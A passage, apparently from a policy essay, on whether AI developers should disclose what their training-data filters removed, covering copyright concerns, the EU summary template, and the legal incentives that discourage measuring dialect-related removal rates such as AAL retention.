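A list of sources also raises copyright concerns, because it helps rightsholders find out whom to sue. In the EU, helping them do so is one of the summary's stated purposes, so lawmakers there have already rejected this concern as a reason for complete secrecy. Disclosing what a filter removed is less risky than disclosing what it kept, because the model didn't train on the removed pages. Publishing the removed pages themselves could expose private details, illegal images or other people's copyrighted work, and O'Brien and colleagues withheld the pages they removed because those pages concerned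 hazardous biology. A table of removal rates would avoid most of these problems.

Developers may also have a reason not to measure the losses. The National Law Review advises employers to run disparity analyses through a lawyer, because opponents in a lawsuit might otherwise obtain the results. A developer could worry that a table showing a retention ratio of 0.03 for AAL would be used against it in court or in the press. The Uniform Guidelines counter this incentive by letting agencies draw conclusions from missing records. The EU's template has no such provision, so a provider that never calculates a retention ratio can leave it out without breaking any rule.
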